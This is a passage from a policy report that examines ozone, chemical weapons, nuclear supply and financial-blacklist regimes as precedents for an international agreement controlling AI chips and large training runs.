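Another explanation is that the biggest consumers of CFCs would have cut them without any threat. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that acting alone was worthwhile for the United States and some other countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country cut them.

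Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol made a difference. Some economists have argued instead that it only wrote down what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason's result supports the treaty's measures as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the funding.

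Different countries probably joined for different reasons. The United States had enough reason to act on its own, China and India wanted money, and South Korea had exports to protect. The trade ban probably also reassured the founders that their factories would not lose business to non-parties. If this explanation is right, an AI coalition that copied the ban without the payments could expect to attract trading nations, but perhaps not large countries that could supply themselves.

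### A trade ban that starts in 2033

In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), setting up something close to a new test of the trade ban. HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the treaty text published by the British foreign ministry, the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties begins on 1 January 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment.

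By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, as allAfrica reports, so the ban should start on schedule. Governments could have waited until 2032 and still avoided the ban, but most ratified earlier, which suggests that other reasons mattered more to them. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the fund spent $18.7 million in 141 developing countries to support ratification and prepare for the new duties. The distant ban still mattered to American manufacturers, who urged the Senate to approve the amendment in 2022 and warned that they would otherwise lose export markets from 2033.

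The briefing reports that all but one of the richer parties have met their first targets, and that global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

### Smuggling and secret production

The ten-year delay for developing countries created a black market. Rich countries stopped making most CFCs by the end of 1995, but factories elsewhere could legally continue. Americans still had millions of cars whose air conditioners needed CFCs, and a US tax had made the remaining supplies expensive. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, which remained legal, or declared that shipments were only passing through. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year, although nobody could measure it reliably. Much of it came from countries that had joined the treaty, so the ban on trade with non-parties could not have stopped that part.

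Russia was a major source. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss its deadline for ending production. The other parties allowed it to export only to a few former Soviet states, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which shut by the end of 2000. The coalition again combined money with a trade restriction, here against a party in breach rather than a non-party.

The parties responded to smuggling by requiring every member to license imports and exports, so that the importing and exporting countries could compare their records of a shipment. The problem persists. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaigners at the November 2026 meeting complained of illegal and mislabelled refrigerants across Africa, where governments have proposed stronger action.

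Licences do not reveal secret production. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Air samples revealed the violation because the gas spreads around the world. A secret training run produces no such signal, so an AI coalition would have to rely on chip records, electricity use, inspections and informants.

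### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals used to make these weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so banning all chemical trade with non-parties would have been impractical. The convention divides the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and sets a different trade rule for each.

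| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and chemicals one step away from them, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned since April 1997 |
| 2: dangerous ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, after three years in which exports needed a certificate |
| 3: chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War poison used to make plastics | Exports allowed with a certificate |

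The importing country's government issues the certificate. It must promise that buyers will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on, and it must name the buyers and state the quantities. The members agreed to consider stricter measures for Schedule 3 chemicals after five years but did not extend the ban to them. They also exempted some diluted mixtures and retail goods from the Schedule 2 ban.

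The approaching trade bans helped build American support for the treaty. The US chemical industry's main trade association told senators that staying out could cost its members about $600 million a year in sales, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Exclusion gave these companies a reason to lobby their own government to join, whereas MIRI fears that companies will lobby against an AI agreement. The chemical companies could also lobby their government more effectively than a foreign government could.

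The convention had less success with states that saw chemical weapons as important to their security. Syria stayed outside for 16 years and built a large arsenal. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and international investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again. Egypt, Israel and North Korea still have not joined, despite losing access to Schedule 2 chemicals. A modern economy can do without these imports fairly easily, so the ban puts little pressure on a government with military reasons to refuse.

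### Hazardous waste and wildlife

Two other environmental treaties let members trade with outsiders on equivalent terms. The Basel Convention of 1989, which governs shipments of hazardous waste, bans this trade between parties and non-parties, but Article 11 allows a party to make a separate agreement with a non-party if the agreement protects the environment at least as well as the convention does.

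The United States has used this exception for decades. It signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and it still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other industrialised countries under separate agreements. The exception keeps useful trade going under decent standards, but it removes much of the reason to join. A major power that can get equivalent access through separate agreements may never accept the treaty's other duties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which compares such rules, suggests that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider completely banning imports of covered plastics from non-parties.

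CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, is even more accommodating. A party may accept wildlife from a non-party if the exporting country's competent authorities issue documents comparable to the permits that CITES requires.

CITES reserves its harshest measures for countries that do not enforce its rules, including its own members. In 1991, it called on members to stop all wildlife trade with Thailand, a member that had become a centre for smuggling. Thailand passed a new wildlife law, and the suspension ended in 1992. The Thai government knew exactly what it had to do and could do it within a year. An AI rule could work the same way if it tied each restriction to a specific failing, such as the lack of a licensing law.

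### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI chips resemble CFCs in some ways that suit a trade ban. Officials can see and count them, a small number of companies make them, and a country that loses its suppliers cannot quickly replace them. Advanced chips are also much harder to make than CFCs, which China and India could produce for themselves. An import ban on AI services would be harder to enforce than the ban on refrigerators, because the services do not pass through customs. Copied models would be harder still to stop, because a single stolen file can supply a whole country without any further manufacturing.

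The treaties also differ in how much cheating they can withstand. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so the Protocol could succeed even though thousands of tonnes of banned substances were smuggled. KT Press reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. An AI agreement meant to prevent every catastrophic project might fail even if it stopped 99.5% of them.

Complying with the Montreal Protocol became cheap because refrigerators also work with other gases. Nobody has a harmless substitute that would give a government the same economic and military advantages as a frontier AI model. A coalition could offer narrower systems or supervised access to its own models, which might be good enough for a hospital or a bank but probably not for a general who wants an advantage over a rival. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better guide here, and it is discouraging, because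 some countries have stayed out despite its trade restrictions. Most of its members also gave up little by joining, because well-equipped armies had come to consider chemical weapons of limited use, and few generals think that about AI.

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans have also been slow to take effect. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* recalls that Mostafa Tolba, the UN official who helped to create the Protocol, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. It began with modest cuts, which kept the cost of joining low, and raised its demands as alternatives improved. This is a sensible way to handle the trade-off in Nordhaus's model between a strict agreement and a large one. However, the first export ban came more than five years after the signing, and the HFC ban will start more than 16 years after the Kigali meeting. If an AI coalition took that long, outsiders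 might already have all the chips they needed.

The exemption for compliant non-parties may be the easiest part to borrow. It would suit Taiwan, which could not easily join an AI treaty. The coalition could grant it for a year at a time, as the ozone parties did for Poland and Turkey. Those countries only had to submit figures on chemicals, but an AI exemption would probably have to require inspections, because a government would not report a training run it wanted to hide.

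## Nuclear supply in exchange for inspection

Countries have made nuclear supply depend on inspection for more than half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, treats the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology as long as they let inspectors in.

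Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, but it does not oblige any particular supplier to sell any particular item. A government that has given up nuclear weapons may still find that nobody will sell it a uranium enrichment plant, and developing countries have complained about this for decades.

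Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each party without nuclear weapons to place all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors check the country's accounts against their own measurements, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anything moves between visits. Article III.2 forbids every party from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply to the material.

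Article III.2 also covers sales to non-parties, but a non-party had to accept inspection only of the material connected with its purchase, while a party had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. A non-party could therefore buy one reactor under safeguards and run another without inspection.

### How suppliers tightened the rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define the equipment it restricts, and exporters interpreted it differently. In 1971 some of the parties formed the Zangger Committee, named after its first chairman, which drew up a "trigger list". Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The buyer must also promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion and to resell it only on the same conditions. The committee agreed on these terms about two months after India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 (Strulak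 1993, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

India's plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. Its seven founders included the Soviet Union and France, a major exporter that was outside the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. Their guidelines, finished in 1977, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, both of which can produce material for bombs. Enrichment plants concentrate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel.

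The guidelines still allowed a buyer to keep some of its facilities closed to inspectors. To close this gap, suppliers had to demand full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, before any sale. Six countries, including Canada and the United States, had adopted this condition by 1978, but other suppliers would not. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames their commercial interests. A supplier that insisted on full inspection could lose the contract to one that didn't. The group held no meetings for more than 13 years, although its members kept applying the guidelines.

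The Gulf War of 1991 revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq, a party to the NPT, turned out to have built a large secret weapons programme, partly with dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. The group's guidelines did not cover these goods. In 1992, 18 years after India's test, the members agreed to control about 65 dual-use items and to require full-scope safeguards for significant new nuclear exports. *The history of the NSG*, the group's own account, records that the NPT's parties endorsed the full-scope condition in 1995.

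Suppliers have added other conditions, including physical protection of nuclear material and limits on resale, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. Buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet further conditions, such as having an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more access to look for undeclared activities.

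It is hard to say whether the 1992 condition brought any country under inspection. Argentina and Brazil had stayed out of the NPT and kept some plants closed to inspectors, but they accepted full-scope safeguards in December 1991, a few months before the group adopted its rule. Germany, which had sold reactors to both, began demanding such safeguards in 1990, so pressure from a supplier may have helped. The two countries had also returned to civilian rule and were ending their rivalry, which may have mattered more.

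### Consensus decisions and voluntary rules

The NSG has 48 participating governments. It has no treaty or formal secretariat, and it cannot approve or block a sale. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and decides on its own export licences, according to the NSG's website. A government that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others, and they consult that government before approving a similar transfer. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the item by trying one supplier after another. Almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes.

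Changing the guidelines takes consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. A government can also interpret an existing rule to suit itself. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station over the objections of most other members, calling the shipment a safety measure. China joined the group in 2004 and has since built several reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. China argues that an agreement it made before joining covers these reactors. Other members protested but had no penalty to impose.

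Even so, a voluntary group didn't have to wait for parliaments to ratify anything, and it could include France. AI chip suppliers could set up a similar group faster than they could negotiate a treaty, but it would do little to stop a member determined to sell to a particular customer.

### India

India refused to join the NPT, which it considered unfair because five countries could keep weapons that the others had to renounce. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for the American-built Tarapur power plant. These cutoffs did not stop India's weapons programme, because India already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant that it could run without help. It tested weapons again in 1998.

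Exclusion did much more damage to India's electricity supply than to its weapons programme. Indian engineers had to complete and copy Canadian reactor designs on their own, and the country has little good uranium ore. By 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel. A few bombs need far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so the shortage mostly affected the civilian programme. A government short of AI chips could likewise supply its military projects first.

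On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed to let its members sell nuclear goods to India without full-scope safeguards. In return, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol, align its export controls with the group's, and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology. The waiver did not directly mention what would happen if India conducted another nuclear test, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008).

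Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime". WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation, complained that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that opposed the deal. Reluctant sellers had used the consensus rule to delay full-scope safeguards for years, but these six governments could not use it to hold out against the United States, the group's most powerful member.

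The waiver brought more of India's reactors under inspection, which 34 years of exclusion alone had failed to do. It also showed other governments that a large country could keep its nuclear weapons and eventually get the trade. Washington wanted India as a partner, partly because of China's rise, and a future AI coalition might be tempted to make a similar exception for a large country that hasn't joined. India is still not a member of the NSG, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms* reports that it was seeking support for membership when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Slovakia in 2026.

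### Pakistan and the Khan network

India's test gave Pakistan a stronger motive to build a bomb. Pakistan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but France pulled out in 1978 under American pressure. This probably delayed Pakistan's production of plutonium by many years. Pakistan made faster progress with uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He returned home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistani buyers then ordered parts from European firms, often legally, because export rules did not cover many individual components.

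The United States did not keep up its own pressure on Pakistan. It cut off aid over the enrichment programme in 1979 but resumed aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. By the time the United States cut off most aid again in 1990, Pakistan could probably already build a nuclear weapon, and it tested several in 1998.

Khan also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the NSG. Libya gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards, and Khan confessed the following year. The suppliers had written their rules for companies in a few industrial countries, and Khan found manufacturers elsewhere. Exclusion had helped to create a supplier willing to sell to other excluded countries.

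### North Korea

North Korea had little nuclear trade to lose. Its main reactor, at Yongbyon, resembles a British design from the 1950s whose details were public, and it runs on North Korean uranium. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under its safeguards agreement until 1992. They soon found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until the agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January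 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal and claimed it had to wait only one more day.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions that eventually banned most of the country's main exports, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. The sanctions depend heavily on China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. The earlier offer of benefits in exchange for inspection interrupted plutonium production for longer than any of the sanctions did, though it did not end the weapons programme.

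The NPT does not require a departing party to hand over what it built as a member. MIRI's draft AI agreement has such a requirement for chips, although MIRI doubts that it would always work.

### Iran

Iran has remained in the NPT and claims a right under Article IV to enrich uranium, while other governments accuse it of violating Article III. Suppliers refused to sell it much of what it wanted. A German company abandoned the half-built Bushehr power station after the 1979 revolution, and China dropped plans for a uranium-processing plant in 1997 under American pressure. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network instead. These refusals slowed Iran down, but it had built an enrichment plant by the early 2000s.

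In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which told Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. This is the best evidence in the four cases that coercion can work when the target has a believable way out. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and restored its own sanctions. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

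The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. UN sanctions returned later that year. More strikes followed in a war that began on 28 February 2026.

Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The agency can no longer account for this stock. Murphy (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged. In a report of 13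 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026).

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had put off this step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). New sanctions would need nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member. Russia and China, which are permanent members, voted against the referral, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Iran says it will resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

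The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants that export controls had failed to prevent. They also led Iran to end the inspections that other governments had relied on to know where its uranium was. MIRI sees force as a backup for an AI agreement, but governments that use it should expect to lose much of the information that inspectors provide.

### What exclusion deterred and what assistance encouraged

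These four countries are a poor sample for judging exclusion because they don't include governments that decided not to start a weapons programme. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for this deterrent effect using statistics on nuclear programmes around the world from 1950 to 2000, a data set of US sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the American threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that sanctions since then had not stopped programmes already under way but had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. Most of the countries that went ahead were isolated and had less to lose.

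Miller's result supports the argument that exclusion works best before a government has committed itself. It also fits the United Arab Emirates' willingness to accept American security conditions for chips. But countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, which gives them less reason to want a bomb. Fear of losing an ally and fear of losing trade are therefore hard to tell apart in the data. Both fears would influence China less, because it has no American protection to lose and can replace more of what the United States withholds.

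Competition among suppliers can weaken the threat to withhold supply. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, uses this competition to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons, when some analysts in the 1960s expected 25 or more. When suppliers compete freely, buyers can play them off against each other. The great powers can restrain this competition, most effectively when one of them dominates and least effectively when several are fierce rivals. By this argument, even though chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear technology, now is a bad time to organise a suppliers' agreement on them because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

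The peaceful nuclear assistance that the NPT offers its members also carries a risk of spreading weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) looked at the IAEA's own technical help and found that countries which received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

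Some of this association may exist because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. The finding is still plausible, since enriching uranium to the level that power stations use takes more than half of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. An AI coalition that rewarded members with chips and training would face a similar problem. Access to a finished medical or weather model would teach members much less about building a dangerous model.

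### Comparing uranium with AI chips

Belfield, who modelled his Secure Chips Agreement on the NPT, compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both depend on an input that is hard to produce and possible to regulate, and both need large facilities that outsiders can detect. He expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. A government could not easily hide a data centre of that size.

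In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Khan's centrifuge designs were useful because ordinary engineering companies could make the parts. An advanced chip factory needs many specialised machines and years of experience running them, so stolen drawings would be much less useful. Few companies could supply advanced chips the way the Malaysian factory supplied centrifuge parts to Libya.

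The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and will be much the same in ten years. At the IAEA's rate, one weapon would take about 44 kg of Iran's stock. By contrast, nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce a dangerous AI model, as Scher and colleagues admit, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. Their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is already below what developers used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Belfield concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

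Inspection would also have to work differently for AI chips. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, which a bomb must contain, by weighing material. A chip looks the same before and after training a banned model, so inspectors would have to know what the chips had been computing as well as where they were. Confiscating the chips afterwards would not remove copies of the model.

The NPT's bargain also depends on a fairly clear technical line between a peaceful product and a weapon. A supplier can deliver reactor fuel enriched to about 4%, which cannot explode unless someone enriches it much further. AI has no equivalent, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a hacking model, and one capable model can do both medical and weapons research. Supervised computing clusters are the closest substitute, but the supervisor must stay involved for as long as members use them.

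The most important difference is probably political. The NSG included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, and Strulak insists that it was never directed against either side of the Cold War. Despite their rivalry, both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. American restrictions on AI chips are aimed mainly at China, which therefore has a strong reason to help other countries get around them. If both governments came to fear what a third country might build, a suppliers' group for chips would look much more like the nuclear one.

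Such a group would also have to move faster. The IAEA agreed on its model for NPT inspections more than a decade after its founding in 1957, and nuclear suppliers took another twenty years to make full inspection a condition of sale. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an AI agreement takes, the more chips will spread and the weaker supply chokepoints will become.

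## Blacklists and safety ratings for whole countries

Nuclear suppliers decide sale by sale whether a buyer meets their conditions. In banking and aviation, an expert body instead judges how well a whole country regulates the industry, and governments or private companies then limit their dealings with countries that do badly. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed International AI Organization on such bodies.

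The best-known blacklist of countries is run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering (disguising criminal profits as honest income). It now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to most other countries. The standards are not legally binding.

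### How a country gets on and off the grey list

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries study a country's laws and visit to see whether the authorities use them. They grade the country on 40 recommendations, such as making banks identify their customers, and on 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their profits. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country qualifies for further review if it falls short on at least 20 recommendations, falls short on at least three of the six most important ones, or gets the lowest grade on at least six outcomes. FATF can also review a country that delays publication of its evaluation or refuses to join a regional body, so a country can't avoid review by keeping the evaluators out.

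The country then normally has a year to fix the problems. If it does too little, officials from FATF and the regional bodies draw up an action plan with it, its political leaders promise to complete the plan by set dates, and it goes on the grey list. Once the country has finished its plan, experts visit to check that the reforms work and will last, and the members decide by consensus whether to remove it (FATF, 2025). Côte d'Ivoire joined the list in October 2024 and had substantially completed its plan by June 2026. It left in October 2026 after a site visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

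The black list is for countries with the most serious failings. FATF asks governments to make their banks check dealings with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as stopping banks from opening branches there. In November 2026, Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures, while Myanmar faced only the closer checks. Iran reported to FATF five times in 2024 and 2025 without material changes, according to Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026). The United States already bars Iran from most of the dollar system, so a FATF listing adds little.

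Most other countries do what FATF asks. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. The record is impressive, but FATF both sets the reform plans and decides who has completed them, and some of these governments would have reformed anyway.

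### How banks turn a listing into a cost

FATF cannot fine a bank or order it to drop a customer, but a listing still hurts because most banks cannot make foreign payments alone. A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars usually needs an account with a large American bank, called its correspondent, which makes the payment for it. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American rules require the correspondent to assess the risks of such an account, including how well the bank's home country controls money laundering.

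After a listing, the correspondent may ask for more documents, raise its fees or close the account. Closing it is often cheapest, because a small foreign bank brings in little revenue and a mistake can be very expensive. HSBC paid American authorities about $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. FATF itself discourages banks from dropping whole countries, because the customers may turn to unsupervised channels.

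Grey-listing does not by itself require American banks to make extra checks on every customer connected with the country. Other governments give it more legal force. The European Union and the United Kingdom use FATF's lists for their own purposes (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). Private enforcement therefore has considerable support in public law.

Banks in the listed country suffer too, and they can lobby their own government. Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that this is how a listing leads to new laws. American chemical companies had a similar motive to support the Chemical Weapons Convention.

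### Do the lists work?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime. Listed countries did so sooner than others, and the difference was larger where banks did more business across borders, as one would expect if governments feared losing foreign finance. But listed countries also get an action plan, regular monitoring and expert advice, any of which could have led them to pass the laws sooner.

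Morse also found that banks moved money away from listed countries. In quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015, banks' cross-border liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debts, were about 15% lower when a country was on a list. However, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, noticed that her analysis left out every observation with a missing economic statistic, such as inflation or public debt, which removed 37 of the 47 listed countries. When they dropped the economic statistics to include all 47 countries, the fall was only about 3% and could have been due to chance.

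Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no clear effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds. Their results weaken Morse's claim but do not show that listing is harmless, because the margins of error include a fall of about 6% in bank liabilities and a fall of a quarter in share and bond investment.

Studies of payments and new investment find more damage. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) reviews several of them. Using monthly records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, even though the list forbids nothing.

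Lagarda and Verastegui find a smaller effect, with inflows falling by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They compared each country's inflows around the time of its listing with what a statistical model predicted from conditions in the country and the world economy. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. This helps separate the effect of the listing from the slower effects of a country's bad reputation, though other news may have arrived at the same time.

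Older studies found little effect from blacklisting. Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic loss of business. Balakina and colleagues (2017) used annual data on 126 countries and found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims. Lagarda and Verastegui reply that annual figures can hide a sudden fall, and that banks may reduce their exposure during the evaluation, before the country is listed.

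The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. A country can receive fewer payments and less new money while foreigners leave their existing deposits in place. A general flight of investors seems unlikely, but new money probably falls modestly, at least in poorer countries that are open to foreign finance, where Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect concentrated.

Governments may fear a listing more than the damage warrants. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that a German finance ministry official called the lists critical because they made countries afraid of financial harm. When an interviewer asked for an example, he answered, "It's simply believed." *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes governments using this fear to weaken opposition to new laws, and businesses using it to pressure governments. Exaggerated fear can lead countries to comply with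 little harm to anyone, but it may fade as more countries are listed without suffering much.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. A government that expects this has more reason to avoid being listed, but less reason to hurry to get off the list once it is on it.

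### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether governments can license pilots, certify airlines and investigate accidents properly. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators can keep foreign airlines out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries itself, using ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

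The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. Meanwhile, Mexican airlines could not add American routes as travel recovered from the pandemic, while their American competitors could. The FAA was judging Mexico's regulator, so even a well-run airline lost business and had a reason to demand reform. Thailand had less to lose when the FAA downgraded it in December 2015, because Thai Airways had just ended its last American route. ICAO withdrew its safety warning about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

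In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and port authorities more often inspect ships that fly the flag of a country with a poor record.

### Paper compliance, poor countries and politics

Governments can pass the required laws and then ignore them. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) notes that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly, with wealthy countries among the worst.

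FATF grades results as well as laws, and it visits a country before removing it from the list. This sometimes seems to change what officials do. Monaco's convictions for money laundering rose from 3 in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*, and it left the grey list in October 2026. But neither more convictions nor the studies of capital flows prove that there is less laundering.

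The lists also fall mainly on poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) counted only three listed places in the richer "Global North": Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. A poor country may have few trained investigators and little money to hire more. FATF's president said in October 2026 that the least developed countries received the lowest grade on 84% of the outcomes assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

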